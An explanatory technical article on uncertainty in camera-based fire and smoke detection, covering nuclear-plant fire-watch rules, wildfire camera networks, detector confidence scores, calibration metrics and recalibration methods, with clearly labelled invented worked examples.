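# Uncertainty in camera-based fire detection: confidence scores, alarm thresholds and what operators should be told

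## How camera fire watch works and what the detector reports

Fire watch is the task of observing an area to notice fire early. It can be done by a person, a camera system or both together. In a camera system, the images are examined by a detector, which is a vision model trained on labelled pictures of flame and smoke. The detector returns boxes around whatever in the image resembles them, each with a confidence score between 0 and 1. If any score reaches a threshold, the system raises an alarm. The operator is the person who receives the alarm and decides whether to verify it, dismiss it or act on it.

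These systems are used in two settings, and the consequences of a missed fire differ between them. In nuclear and industrial plants, a camera replaces a person who would otherwise stand in the room or walk through it, so it may miss a fire that the person would have caught. In wildfire country, cameras mostly watch places where nobody was looking before. If a camera misses a fire on a remote ridge, the fire goes unreported until somebody phones it in, as it would have without the camera.

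### The person a plant camera would replace

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses the country's reactors, uses "fire watch" for the people as well as the task. The glossary of NRC's *Fire Protection for Nuclear Power Plants* (2021) defines them as people who provide additional or compensatory coverage of some part of the plant or its work, whether to spot a fire or to notice anything that could lead to one. Coverage is additional during hot work, which means cutting, welding, grinding and anything else that involves heat, sparks or open flame. It is compensatory when some part of the plant's own fire protection is out of service. (There is a newer revision of the guide, but according to NRC's *Regulatory Guide* notice it fixes typographic errors and leaves the guidance substantially as it was.)

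How often a fire watch has to check an area depends mostly on whether automatic detection still works there. K. Sullivan of Brookhaven National Laboratory describes the patterns in the NRC's 2015 report *Compensatory and Alternative Regulatory Measures for Nuclear Power Plant Fire Protection (CARMEN-FIRE)*. A continuous watch stays in a single fire area, a part of the plant that fire-rated barriers separate from the rest. Plants typically need one where no automatic detection exists. An hourly watch visits its areas 24 times in 24 hours, with a margin of fifteen minutes on each round. It is the most widely used measure of its kind and is usually enough where automatic detection still works. A roving patrol visits once every eight hours, which NRC staff have accepted only in particular circumstances, such as impairments inside the reactor containment.

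A continuous fire watch doesn't have to stay in one room. One person may cover several, passing each about every fifteen minutes, if the rooms are all in the same fire area and nobody is welding, grinding or burning there. *Considerations regarding the Use of Computer Vision Machine Learning* (Al Rashdan, Shaffer and colleagues, 2021) defines it more loosely, as an inspection every fifteen minutes by someone who need not remain in the area. NRC staff have been stricter, concluding in 1998 that one plant had not justified its change to having a single continuous watch patrol several fire areas.

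A camera that takes a picture every few seconds easily beats all of these intervals, but it is less clear whether it can do the rest of a fire watch's job. A fire watch can smell smoke, notice a pile of rags before it burns, and work out the size, source and type of a fire. In 2009 NRC inspectors found maintenance staff using a power grinder that threw sparks four to five feet, with no fire watch posted because the plant's procedure no longer required one. According to the NRC report, the inspectors objected that a fire might have been detected late, and also that a person on the spot could have closed doors and kept it from neighbouring areas.

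Other employers and authorities describe fire watch similarly. Nassau County's *A Guide for Fire Watch Personnel* describes it as a temporary measure for buildings with impaired alarms or sprinklers. *Fire Watch and Patrol* (2025), from the wood-products company West Fraser, says that the person on watch can stop the hot work. That person must do no other task, always be able to see the work, and stay for an hour after it ends.

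### Smoke cameras in wildfire country

One afternoon in March, an AI system detected what looked like smoke on a camera feed from the Coconino National Forest in Arizona. Human analysts checked that it was not cloud or dust, then alerted the state's forest service and its largest electric utility, Arizona Public Service. Crews held what became the Diamond Fire to under seven acres. *AI joins the wildfire watch across the West* (Pineda and Peterson, 2026) gives this as an example of how these camera networks now run. Arizona Public Service had nearly 40 such cameras at the time and planned to have 71 by the end of the summer. Xcel Energy had installed 126 in Colorado. ALERTCalifornia, which researchers at the University of California San Diego developed and the state fire agency Cal Fire uses, has about 1,240.

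Many of the cameras outside California are part of a system run by Pano AI, a San Francisco company that charges around $50,000 per camera per year, including a round-the-clock monitoring centre. Its chief executive, Sonia Kastner, says in WHQR's *AI is watching for wildfires across the drought-stricken West* (2026) that a human reviews every alert before it goes out, because false alarms are especially unwelcome when crews are fighting other fires. The early system once mistook a snow blower on a Colorado mountain for smoke. Neal Driscoll, who founded ALERTCalifornia, also credits human intervention with keeping false positives low there and says it helps train the system.

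Software checks the images first because no realistic number of staff could review them all. ALERTCalifornia's cameras record 10 million images a day, which works out to roughly one per camera every ten or eleven seconds.

The published results are encouraging but count only successful detections. Cal Fire says the cameras detected 915 fires in 2025 before the public reported them, and Pano AI says its technology detected 725 US wildfires that year. Neither gives the number of fires the cameras missed or the number of alarms analysts rejected, so nobody can calculate any error rate from these figures.

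### One frame, from camera to dispatch

Suppose a ridge-top camera takes a picture at three in the afternoon. (The picture and its numbers are invented.) A thin grey column rises from behind a distant hill, and a tractor is raising dust closer to the camera.

Some uncertainty comes from the image itself, before any model runs, and later stages can't recover detail that the camera didn't record. A distant smoke column may cover only a few dozen pixels, haze can wash out most of its contrast, and a hill can hide the fire below it. Image compression may blur the smoke further.

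The detector then draws boxes around possible smoke in the image and scores each one. Suppose it returns four boxes: two over the column, scored 0.62 and 0.55, one over the dust at 0.31, and one on the edge of a cloud at 0.04. This step adds a second kind of uncertainty, because the model was trained on a different set of images, which may not include this hillside in this light. The scores are the system's only numerical measure of uncertainty, and 0.62 does not necessarily mean a 62 percent chance of smoke. Software commonly discards boxes below a low minimum score, which would remove the cloud from the record immediately.

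The next step removes duplicates, since detectors tend to propose the same object several times. The usual method, non-maximum suppression, keeps the highest-scoring box, deletes any other box that overlaps it by more than a set limit, and repeats with the next highest-scoring box that remains. Overlap is the area two boxes share divided by the total area they cover. If both boxes over the column are 8 pixels wide and 10 high, and one is 2 pixels to the right of the other, they share 60 pixels and together cover 100, an overlap of 0.6. With a limit of 0.5, the method deletes the box with the lower score, 0.55. This is usually sensible, since two near-copies from one model are hardly independent evidence, but it also removes any sign of uncertainty about where the smoke was.

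An alarm system needs one number for the whole frame, called the image score. The simplest choice is the highest remaining score, here 0.62. The dust, at 0.31, does not affect it, and a frame with five suspicious plumes could get the same image score.

The system then compares the score with an alarm threshold. If the threshold is 0.5, frames scored 0.51 and 0.99 both raise an alarm, while frames scored 0.49 and 0.01 both raise none. This is the crudest loss of information in the chain. It does more harm when no alarm is raised, because an operator can look again at a doubtful alarm but has no reason to look at a frame that never raised one.

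Some designs throw the score away earlier. Griffel, Al Rashdan and Boza (2021), in *Detecting Fire with Machine Learning-Enabled Visual Monitoring for Nuclear Power Plant Environments*, built a network at Idaho National Laboratory that draws no boxes and sorts whole frames into "flame" and "no flame". Internally it computes a raw number for each class, *a* for flame and *b* for no flame, and converts them with the softmax function:

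score for flame = e^*a* / (e^*a* + e^*b*)

If *a* exceeds *b* by 0.1, the score is about 0.52; if it exceeds *b* by 4.6, the score is about 0.99. The network then assigns the class with the higher score, so it labels both frames "flame". Because the two classes' scores add up to 1, picking the higher one is the same as using a threshold of 0.5. That threshold follows from the arithmetic and doesn't account for how much worse a missed fire is than a false alarm.

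The operator receives the alarm with a picture and, on some consoles, the score. The operator can make mistakes but may also add new information by comparing earlier frames, checking another camera, or knowing that a farmer has a permit to burn that day. If the operator dismisses the alarm, there is usually no further response, even if the detector had found a real fire. If the operator passes it on, a dispatcher still has to choose a response. Patrick Roberts of the research organisation RAND told Pineda and Peterson that even after a correct detection, someone must decide whether to send help at once, monitor the fire, or think about evacuation.

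### Counting the errors

To evaluate a system at a given threshold, testers run it on images whose content is known and count four outcomes. The counts below are also invented.

| | Alarm | No alarm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image shows smoke | 180 | 20 | 200 |
| Image shows no smoke | 40 | 760 | 800 |
| Total | 220 | 780 | 1,000 |

The miss rate is the share of smoke images that raise no alarm, here 20 of 200, or 10 percent. The false alarm rate is the share of smoke-free images that raise an alarm, here 40 of 800, or 5 percent. Precision is the share of alarms that are real, here 180 of 220, or about 82 percent. The last two are easy to confuse. In this table the false alarm rate is 5 percent, but 18 percent of alarms are false. Precision also depends on how many smoke images the tester included, so precision on a test set is a poor guide to precision in real use.

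Human checking changes the figures in the table. Suppose analysts correctly reject 36 of the 40 false alarms but wrongly dismiss 9 of the 180 real ones. Precision rises to about 98 percent, since 171 of the 175 alarms they pass on are real, but the miss rate also rises, from 10 to 14.5 percent. Anyone quoting an error rate for a camera network should say whether it was measured before or after analysts checked the alarms.

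Whether errors are counted per image or per event matters just as much. Suppose the 200 smoke images come from ten fires, with twenty images of each. If all 20 misses belong to one fire, the system never detected that fire, and its miss rate per fire is 10 percent. If the misses are the first two images of every fire, the system detected all ten fires, each two images late, and its miss rate per fire is zero. Similarly, forty false alarm images could be forty separate interruptions for the operator or one dust cloud that took seven minutes to settle.

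Detector developers usually count boxes. The standard benchmark figure, mean average precision, averages the precision of the boxes over all levels of completeness (recall) as the score cut-off falls, and then over classes such as flame and smoke. A box counts as correct only if it overlaps a hand-drawn one closely enough. This is a reasonable way to compare detectors, but it measures alarm performance only indirectly. A detector that finds one plume out of three misses two boxes but still raises the alarm. A box drawn too loosely around a real plume may count as an error even though it would be useful to an operator. The average also covers many cut-offs, while an installed system uses only one.

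### The Idaho prototype of 2019

The reference point for nuclear plants is a prototype from Idaho National Laboratory, described in *Automating Fire Watch in Industrial Environments through Machine Learning-Enabled Visual Monitoring* (Al Rashdan, Griffel and Powell, 2019). Al Rashdan and colleagues wanted to replace the person stationed in the room with a camera to cut costs, because most of a nuclear plant's operation and maintenance spending goes on its workforce. They chose ordinary visible-light video because it resembles what a human watch does, which they expected to make validation simpler.

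The team could not set fires in a range of industrial rooms and film them, so they took their training data from YouTube-8M, a public collection in which Google supplies 1,024 numbers summarising each second of video instead of the footage itself. They kept 663 of 1,000 records, about half with fire and half with industrial scenes without it. A convolutional network, the usual tool for single images, stayed at about 50 percent accuracy, no better than guessing. The team suspected that Google's processing had removed the features the network needed, and that single frames left out how fire changes over time. They therefore switched to a long short-term memory network (LSTM), which carries information forward from one frame to the next.

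The finished prototype first used colour rules to mark every pixel whose mix of red, green and blue matched flame. It then cropped regions with at least 300 such pixels and converted each crop into the same 1,024-number format as the training data. The paper describes the 300-pixel minimum as arbitrary, although it was chosen after some exploration. The LSTM classified ten consecutive seconds at a time as fire or no fire, in windows that overlapped by two seconds. A video was classified as fire if most of its windows were.

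Anything the colour rules reject never reaches the network. Smoke was not a target, and a pale or bluish flame would probably fail the colour test. A small fire that dipped below 300 pixels for a single second would break the run of ten frames that the LSTM required. The majority vote suits short clips better than live monitoring. It would miss a fire that started eight minutes into a ten-minute recording, and a live feed has no end point at which to take a vote.

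The prototype's miss rate depended on the unit counted. It missed 5 percent of the windows that contained fire, but none of the videos. The published tables report both results only as fire or no fire, without scores. Griffel and colleagues later went back to single frames with a deeper convolutional network and 12,372 actual images, and this time the network learned the task.

### Carts, cameras and permission

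Plants were interested in cameras well before machine learning was involved. One utility asked to replace continuous fire watches with remote camera monitoring, but the NRC found the request not acceptable, according to the catalogue entry for the agency's *Forwards safety evaluation re alternative compensatory measures for continuous fire watches* (2024). That is the year the record was released, and the decision is probably much older. According to the 2015 NRC report, standard closed-circuit television can strengthen a human watch in unusual conditions, such as high radiation, but video-based detection might, under certain conditions, be an effective alternative to the usual measures.

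By April 2021 some plants had gone further and replaced the hourly compensatory watch with a wheeled cart carrying cameras and sensors. *Reduce Manual Compensatory Fire Watch Costs Using Mobile Fire Watch Carts* (2021), from EPRI, the US power industry's research institute, says that commercial nuclear sites already use these carts without any change to their licences. Keeping one fire watch staffed around the clock takes the equivalent of 3.8 full-time employees, while a cart costs roughly $5,000 to $12,000. The report does not mention machine learning, so it is not evidence that any plant has relied on a trained detector. It also rules out the carts for hot work, because a cart cannot put out a fire or take responsibility for people's safety.

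The regulatory requirements for a trained detector are less settled. In their 2021 study, Al Rashdan and colleagues imagine a similar mobile unit, a crash cart or suitcase with a detector inside. They think a single unit at a plant under the older, prescriptive fire rules would likely need no prior NRC approval, only a safety evaluation that the plant keeps on file for inspectors. Using several units at once could affect the plant's ability to shut down safely in a fire, in which case the plant would probably need approval first. It would probably also need approval before changing a licence condition. They present this as research and state that it is not licensing guidance.

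## When a confidence score can be read as a probability

In the ridge-top example, the detector gave its best box a score of 0.62. That usually can't be read as a 62 percent chance of smoke until someone has checked and corrected the detector's scores using labelled images. If scores can be read as probabilities, an operator can weigh the chance of smoke against the cost of sending a crew, and a buyer can compare the scores of two rival systems.

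Sandireddy (2026), in *Calibrated Alarm Thresholds for Compact Fire and Smoke Detectors*, ran two public detectors on the same 4,306 test images. Both ranked the images very well, scoring a randomly chosen image with fire or smoke above a randomly chosen image without either more than 99 percent of the time. But at an alarm threshold of 0.5, one detector missed 17.3 percent of the images showing fire or smoke and the other missed 8.4 percent. Their scores apparently run on different scales, and a user could not tell this without labelled images.

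### How training produces the score

For each candidate box and each class, the last layer of a detector computes a raw number, *z*, which can be any size and either sign. Another function then squeezes it into the range from 0 to 1. The softmax function described earlier does this when the classes compete with one another. Many detectors use the sigmoid function, which treats each class separately:

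score = 1 / (1 + e^(−*z*))

A raw number of 0 becomes 0.5, 2 becomes 0.88, and 5 becomes 0.993. The function guarantees the range and nothing else.

A detector's raw confidence scores are determined by its training. People first draw boxes around the flame and smoke in thousands of images. Software then compares the detector's boxes with the hand-drawn ones and adjusts the network to lower a penalty. A common penalty is the log loss, which is −ln(score) for a box that matches a real object and −ln(1 − score) for a box that doesn't. In theory this should produce probabilities, because the expected log loss is lowest when the score equals the true chance of a match, as Gilg, Teepe and colleagues note in *The Box Size Confidence Bias Harms Your Object Detector* (2021).

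Training lowers the penalty only on the training images. Once a large network gets nearly all of those right, training can still lower the penalty by pushing the scores towards 0 and 1. Raising a correct box's score from 0.90 to 0.99 cuts its penalty from 0.105 to 0.010, but doesn't make a similar box on a new hillside any more likely to be correct.

Memorising training data is the usual explanation for overconfidence, according to Lane (2025), in *A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics*, but it can't be the only one. Lane cites work showing that some simple classifiers are overconfident even with few parameters and plenty of data, and other work in which a network's structure affected calibration more than its size did. Some recent networks are among the best calibrated. A detector's age and size therefore don't show how far its scores can be trusted.

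*A Review of Uncertainty Calibration in Pretrained Object Detectors* (2022) found that post-processing, the steps applied to the network's output, significantly changes a detector's calibration. Duplicate removal is a likely cause, because benchmarks count a second box on the same plume as an error. Testers should therefore check calibration on the boxes that remain after post-processing, using the installed system's settings.

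### What counts as a correct box

A detector is calibrated if, among its detections with score *s*, the share that match a real object is *s*:

P(match | score = *s*) = *s*, for every *s* from 0 to 1

In *Multivariate Confidence Calibration for Object Detection*, Küppers, Kronenberger and colleagues (2020) give the example of 100 detections that all score 0.9, of which 90 should be correct. This describes a group of detections, and any single one is either correct or not, so one false alarm at 0.9 doesn't show that the scores are miscalibrated. The paper also gives a stricter definition, in which the score has to equal the share of correct detections separately for each class and for every position and size of box.

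Whether a box matches depends on how much it must overlap the hand-drawn one. Suppose 100 boxes score 0.8, and 80 of them overlap a real plume by at least 0.5, but only 55 by at least 0.75. The scores are perfectly calibrated under the looser rule but 25 percentage points too high under the stricter one. Küppers and colleagues measured this effect on COCO, a standard collection of photographs of everyday objects. The scores of Faster R-CNN, a widely used detector, differed from the share of correct boxes by an average of 19.2 percentage points when the required overlap was 0.6 and 32.5 points when it was 0.75.

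This problem is worse for smoke than for cars or people, because a plume has no sharp edge and two people will draw different boxes around it. It is worst for small plumes. If a detector draws its box two pixels too far to the right, the overlap is 0.95 for a plume 80 pixels wide but only 0.33 for one 4 pixels wide. *Correctness Metric Matters* (2026), on detecting people in infrared drone images, argues that the overlap test fails for tiny objects and replaces it with a measure of closeness that doesn't depend on size.

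A loose rule suits a fire alarm, but even then calibrated box scores don't guarantee a calibrated image score. If a frame contains two separate suspicious plumes, each with a calibrated score of 0.5, and the two are independent, the chance that at least one is real is 0.75. An image score that takes the highest box score would still be 0.5. A system that shows operators an image score therefore needs a separate calibration check on whole frames.

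### Measuring the error

No test set has enough boxes with a score of exactly 0.62 to check that value alone, so testers group similar scores into bins. For each bin they compare the mean score with the share of boxes that are correct. The expected calibration error (ECE) is the average gap, weighted by the number of boxes in each bin:

ECE = Σ (*n*ᵦ / *N*) × |share correct in bin *b* − mean score in bin *b*|

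Here *n*ᵦ is the number of boxes in bin *b* and *N* is the total. Suppose a smoke detector returns 200 boxes on a test set. (These figures are invented, and so are those in the later examples that reuse them.)

| Scores in bin | Boxes | Mean score | Correct boxes | Share correct | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.33 | 100 | 0.20 | 10 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| 0.33 to 0.67 | 60 | 0.50 | 24 | 0.40 | 0.10 |
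| 0.67 to 1 | 40 | 0.90 | 28 | 0.70 | 0.20 |

ECE = 0.5 × 0.10 + 0.3 × 0.10 + 0.2 × 0.20 = 0.12

The scores are too high in every bin, by 12 percentage points on average. A reliability diagram shows this by plotting the share correct in each bin against the mean score. The points lie on the diagonal if the detector is calibrated and below it if the detector is overconfident.

The result depends partly on the width of the bins. Narrow bins show more detail but hold fewer boxes, so the share correct in each is less certain. Even with the 40 boxes in the top bin here, the share correct could easily have been 63 or 77 percent instead of 70.

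The calculation above is the simplest form of the detection expected calibration error (D-ECE), which Küppers and colleagues introduced. Their full version also sorts boxes by position and size, so that scores that are too high in one part of the image don't cancel out scores that are too low in another. They found that the error grew towards the edges of the image. The full version needs many more bins. With five each for the score, the two coordinates, the width and the height, there are 3,125, and the team left out any bin with fewer than eight boxes.

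*Towards Building Self Aware Object Detectors via Reliable Uncertainty Quantification* (2023) introduces a later variant, the localisation-aware error (LaECE). It compares the mean score with the share correct multiplied by the average overlap of the correct boxes, then averages over classes. If the 28 correct boxes in the top bin above had an average overlap of 0.8, the target would be 0.70 × 0.8 = 0.56 instead of 0.70. This target may suit a car that has to steer around an obstacle, but it would mislead a fire-watch operator, who will read 0.56 as the chance of fire when that chance is 0.70.

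All these measures share a weakness. A detector that gave every one of the 200 boxes a score of 0.31 would have an ECE of zero, because 62 of the 200 are correct, and it would be useless. The Brier score avoids this by averaging the squared error of each box:

Brier score = (1/*N*) Σ (score − outcome)²

The Brier score is the mean squared difference between each box's confidence score and its outcome, which is 1 for a correct box and 0 for a false one. Lower is better. If every box has the mean score of its bin, the original detector gets 0.175 and the useless one gets 0.214. A detector that kept the three groups but scored them 0.10, 0.40 and 0.70 would get 0.159. The Brier score therefore depends on both calibration and the ability to tell good boxes from bad ones, and a change in it doesn't show which of the two has changed.

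### Fires that never receive a score

A fire that the detector misses has no box, so it does not affect the ECE, the D-ECE, the LaECE or an ordinary Brier score over boxes. If the invented detector had also missed twenty plumes completely, its ECE would still be 0.12. Küppers and colleagues say they calibrate against precision because missed objects have no score to calibrate.

Conde, Lopes and Premebida (2023), in *A Theoretical and Practical Framework for Evaluating Uncertainty Calibration in Object Detection*, treat a missed object as a detection with a score of zero. One of their measures adds up the squared errors of all the boxes and then adds 1 for each missed object. For the invented detector, the total would be 35 without the twenty missed plumes and 55 with them. When Conde and colleagues added more and more missed objects to the results of a real detector, D-ECE did not change.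 When they degraded the test images with noise and blur, D-ECE rose a little and then fell, as if the detector were improving, while their own measures kept rising. D-ECE probably fell because the hardest objects had dropped out of the list of boxes.

Whether a calibration measure should include missed objects is debatable. Including them mixes two different problems in one figure, and a fire service would learn more from seeing the calibration error and the miss rate side by side. But a low D-ECE alone does not show that a detector misses few fires, and correcting the scores cannot recover the fires it missed. In the worst misses that Sandireddy shows for one of the detectors, including a tiny fire on the horizon and a faint plume in haze, the detector drew no box even with a minimum score of 0.001.

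### Two ways to correct the scores

Recalibration leaves the detector alone and converts its scores afterwards. Platt scaling does it with two numbers:

1. Run the finished detector on labelled images that played no part in its training. Record each box's score and whether the box matched a real object.
2. Turn each score back into a raw number, *z* = ln(score / (1 − score)).
3. Find the values of *a* and *b* that give the lowest log loss on these boxes when the new score is 1 / (1 + e^(−(*az* + *b*))).
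4. Use the same *a* and *b* for every later detection.

The first number, *a*, stretches or shrinks the scale, and the second, *b*, shifts it. For the invented detector, again assuming every box has the mean score of its bin, the best fit is about *a* = 0.83 and *b* = −0.75. Scores of 0.20, 0.50 and 0.90 become 0.13, 0.32 and 0.75, and the ECE falls from 0.12 to about 0.05. It doesn't reach zero because a curve with only two adjustable numbers can't pass through all three points. Temperature scaling, a simpler and very common method, leaves out *b*. Because a score of 0.5 has a raw number of zero, temperature scaling can't change it, however often boxes with that score are wrong.

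Isotonic regression assumes only that the chance of a match never falls as the score rises. Suppose eight boxes with scores of 0.2, 0.3 and so on up to 0.9 have the outcomes 0, 1, 0, 0, 1, 0, 1, 1, where 1 is a match. Wherever the values fall, the method replaces neighbouring values with their average. The 1, 0, 0 near the start becomes three values of 0.33, and the next 1, 0 becomes two values of 0.5. The result is 0, 0.33, 0.33, 0.33, 0.5, 0.5, 1, 1, which never falls. A new box with a score of 0.4 therefore gets a probability of 0.33. These steps can follow any rising shape, which Platt scaling can't, but the method needs more data. In this example, it assigns a probability of 1 to a score of 0.8 based on only two boxes.

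Neither method makes a detector better at telling smoke from cloud. Platt scaling keeps the boxes in the same order, and isotonic regression can create ties but not reversals. Apart from those ties, the same frames raise alarms as before if the threshold moves along with the scores. If it doesn't, recalibration can do harm. With the Platt fit above, an old score of 0.71 becomes 0.50. An installer who corrected the scores and left the threshold at 0.5 would lose every alarm that used to score between 0.5 and 0.71. (A conformal threshold, which depends only on the ranking of held-out fire images, needs no calibrated scores in the first place.)

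### Recalibration against calibrated training

Several research groups have instead tried to build calibration into training by adding a term to the loss function. *Bridging Precision and Confidence* (2023) reported that its version beat strong calibration baselines on six datasets. Kuzucu, Oksuz and colleagues (2024), in *On Calibration of Object Detectors*, examined how such comparisons were made and found that the simple methods had never been tested fairly.

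The most serious fault in earlier studies was that they fitted the recalibration on images from one collection and tested it on another. Kuzucu and colleagues repeated this with isotonic regression and got a D-ECE of 14.2 points on COCO, worse than the uncorrected detector's 12.8. The error fell to 1.3 points when they fitted the regression on held-out COCO images instead.

The usual tests also measured calibration on boxes with scores above 0.3 but accuracy on the top 100 boxes in each image, so the two figures described different sets of boxes. The choice of 0.3 affected the ranking too. Cal-DETR, the best of the specially trained detectors, did better than temperature scaling at that cut-off but worse at every other one compared. Some of the ordinary detectors also had too little training. On a collection of street scenes, a standard detector had a calibration error of 13.8 points, against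 8.4 for Cal-DETR. After longer training on larger images, the standard detector's error was 2.9 points and Cal-DETR's was 4.0.

The results below are for COCO, with all methods applied to the same basic detector design and only boxes scoring 0.3 or higher counted.

| Method | D-ECE (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| No correction | 12.8 |
| Training penalty of *Bridging Precision and Confidence* | 9.8 |
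| Cal-DETR | 8.7 |
| Isotonic regression | 1.3 |
| Platt scaling | 0.9 |

The comparison favours recalibration in one respect, because recalibration used extra labelled images from the same source as the test images. But its advantage is large, the fitting takes almost no computation, and the method works on a detector that somebody else has trained. Kuzucu and colleagues also recalibrated 14 different detectors, and calibration error fell for every one with no real loss of accuracy. For a camera network, most of the effort goes into obtaining the labelled images. They have to come from the network's own cameras, because the gain can disappear in unfamiliar scenes. If fire is far more common in those images than in what the cameras normally see, the scores also need to be corrected for how rare fire is.

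Anyone who uses these methods also has to decide what the score should predict. Kuzucu and colleagues prefer a score that predicts how well a box overlaps the object, and their standard version fits the correction to that. The alternative is a score that predicts whether the box counts as a match. Platt scaling fitted to matches cut the D-ECE to 0.9 but raised the LaECE from 13.2 to 16.3. When the scaling was fitted to the LaECE instead, the D-ECE was 11.0. A fire watch team should choose a score that predicts matches, and should check which kind its software uses.

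*Correctness Metric Matters* accepts Kuzucu and colleagues' result and concludes that calibrated training is worthwhile only if it fixes something rescaling can't, such as a wrong definition of a correct box.

### A calibration study on fire images

There is less evidence specific to fire. Zhang, Zhou and Gong (2025), in *Learning to Calibrate for Reliable Visual Fire Detection*, added a calibration term to the training of two networks that sort whole images into categories. These networks draw no boxes, so whether a prediction is correct doesn't depend on overlap. One network used DFAN, a set of 3,803 images in twelve categories such as bus fire, forest fire and no fire. The other used EdgeFireSmoke, a set of 49,452 drone images of burned ground, fire and smoke, fog, or green vegetation.

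| Dataset | ECE before | ECE after | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DFAN | 0.054 | 0.040 | 87.5% | 86.9% |
| EdgeFireSmoke | 0.012 | 0.006 | 98.0% | 97.8% |

Zhang and colleagues increased the weight of the added calibration term gradually during training. When they instead applied the full weight from the start, the ECE on EdgeFireSmoke rose to 0.113, more than nine times the figure without the term.

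The DFAN result is hard to apply to alarms. Only 97 of the images show no fire, and only about ten of those are in the test set, so the calibration error mostly concerns telling one kind of fire from another, such as a burning van from a burning pickup. That distinction matters little to an operator. With only about 380 test images spread over fifteen bins, some of the improvement may also be due to chance. EdgeFireSmoke is more relevant because it is much larger and includes fog, but the network was already well calibrated on it.

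ECE compares scores with the share of correct answers. Each answer is either right or wrong, so that share changes in jumps and training can't use it directly. Zhang and colleagues replace it with a smooth formula, but oddly, the formula they print uses only the network's scores and not the true labels. Such a term can push scores up or down, but not according to whether the network was right. The measured errors did fall, though perhaps not for the stated reason. The study doesn't compare the method with Platt scaling or any other recalibration, and given the results of Kuzucu and colleagues, that is the first comparison to ask for.

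### The box-size bias

Two boxes with the same score can have different chances of being correct if one is large and the other small. Gilg and colleagues call this the box size confidence bias and prove that it lowers a detector's expected average precision, which is highest when boxes are ranked by their true chance of being correct. For example, if large boxes with a score of 0.6 are right 80 percent of the time and small ones 40 percent, the ranking mixes the more reliable large boxes with the less reliable small ones.

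One remedy is to recalibrate each size group separately. Gilg and colleagues first tried this with histogram binning, which replaces every score in a bin with the share of boxes in that bin that are correct. With three size groups and seven bins, mean average precision fell from 40.1 to 35.7. Histogram binning gives all the boxes in a bin the same score, which loses their order. After the team interpolated linearly between bins and put an equal number of boxes in each bin, among other changes, mean average precision rose to 40.4.

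Across nine detectors, the effect on a separate test set ranged from a loss of 0.1 to a gain of 0.6. Detectors that first propose regions and then classify them hardly changed, and small models generally gained more than larger ones. The compact detectors that some cameras run on the pole to save bandwidth are therefore likely to have more of the bias. Its direction may differ between detectors, so an operator can't assume that the scores for small boxes are too low or that they are too high.

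A gain of half a point in average precision is small, but the effect on the meaning of a score can be much larger. Küppers and colleagues recalibrated a compact detector called SSD using its scores alone. On the ordinary measure the remaining error was only about 1.3 points, and most people would have stopped there. When they also sorted the boxes by width and height, the error was 10.7 points, barely better than the 11.4 before the correction. A correction that took width and height into account brought it down to 4.7. (The finer measure always runs somewhat higher, because its bins hold fewer boxes.)

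### Distant smoke and very low scores

If a detector's calibration varies with an object's size in the picture, a wildfire camera's scores could be too high for distant smoke, which tends to look small, even if they are right on average. Suppose that 100 boxes score 0.8. Fifty are on apparent plumes nearby, of which 48 are real, and fifty are on distant ones, of which 32 are real. Since 80 of the 100 are correct, the detector looks perfectly calibrated at that score. But a distant box that scores 0.8 has only a 64 percent chance of being correct, and distant plumes are the hardest for an operator to check by eye.

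Lane describes a plot, called a grouping diagram, that can reveal this. It splits the boxes in each bin into two groups, chosen so that their shares of correct answers differ as much as possible. A simpler check is to compute the calibration error separately for near and distant smoke, for day and night, and for each camera, but each group then needs its own labelled fires. With 100 boxes at a score of 0.8, chance alone moves the measured share of correct answers by about four points either way, and few networks will have 100 labelled distant fires available for this check.

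Very low scores are even harder to check. Evaluations often leave them out. The usual D-ECE test starts at 0.3, and Conde and colleagues start their binned measures at 0.1. The recalibration of Kuzucu and colleagues also discards low-scoring boxes before fitting, so that they don't outweigh the rest. Leaving out low scores is reasonable for cars and chairs, but a thin plume on the horizon may never score above 0.1. Sandireddy found that the threshold sometimes had to drop almost to zero to miss only 1 percent of the images with fire or smoke, because some of the hardest images showed only a small distant fire or a faint plume.

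Putting the low-scoring boxes back lowers the ECE without making any score more accurate. Suppose the invented detector also returned 1,800 boxes with a score of 0.01, and nine of them were real plumes. That is 0.5 percent, so the scores are twice as high as they should be, but the gap is only half a percentage point. Counting these boxes with the original 200 cuts the ECE from 0.12 to less than 0.02. The boxes scoring above 0.67 are still overconfident by 20 percentage points, and the nine real plumes still score 0.01.

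## Uncertainty that the score does not show

Recalibration can make a score of 0.5 mean a 50 percent chance that a box is correct, but the score still doesn't show why the detection is uncertain. The picture may be unclear, or the training data may have included nothing like it. An operator should respond differently in each case.

### Two frames with the same score

Suppose a valley camera takes a picture at dawn that shows a thin grey layer along the river. The training set had thousands of similar pictures, in which some of the layers were smoke and some were mist, and they looked the same. The detector gives this layer a score of 0.5. That score is fair, and an experienced lookout with only this picture would do no better. The uncertainty comes from the image, so more training images won't remove it. Researchers call this aleatoric uncertainty.

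That night the same camera photographs snow under the orange floodlights of a new building site. The training set had no snow or floodlights. The detector also gives a glowing snowbank a score of 0.5, but this score is nearly arbitrary, since the same network trained from a different random start might have given 0.1 or 0.9. This is epistemic uncertainty, which comes from gaps in the detector's training. Labelled pictures of floodlit snow would reduce it.

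When a grey layer could be smoke or mist, the system should analyse more frames, because smoke from a growing fire tends to thicken and keep rising from one place, while mist spreads or lifts. More frames don't help with floodlit snow if the detector wasn't trained on similar scenes, because the later frames are just as unlike the training data as the first. A person can easily recognise the snow, so the system should hand monitoring over to a person until the scene changes or somebody retrains the detector.

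There is some evidence that looking longer helps detect smoke. *AI4Fire* (2026) tested six general-purpose AI models on 112 smoke frames and 112 clear ones from 17 fires. With a reference frame for comparison, each model found between 4 and 21 more of the smoke frames and still found all those it had found without one. Miss rates per image fell from 36–49 percent to 26–45 percent. But the false alarm rate rose for four of the models, from at most 2.4 percent to as much as 6 percent. Waiting also gives a plume time to grow, and *SmokeBench* (2025), a test of similar models, found that accuracy depended more on the area of the smoke than on its contrast with the background.

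Specialised detectors can also benefit from extra frames, but they do not always. Lostanlen, Isla and Veith (2024), in *Scrapping The Web For Early Wildfire Detection*, trained a lightweight model on video sequences, and it detected more smoke without losing precision. Hamdan, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *A Large Scale Open-Source Image and Video Dataset for Robust Wildfire Detection*, needed motion estimates to suppress false alarms from fog and from "waterdogs", wisps of cloud that look like smoke. But when they gave a network several frames at once, it was 93.3 percent accurate on ordinary images, compared with 95.2 percent for the single-frame version.

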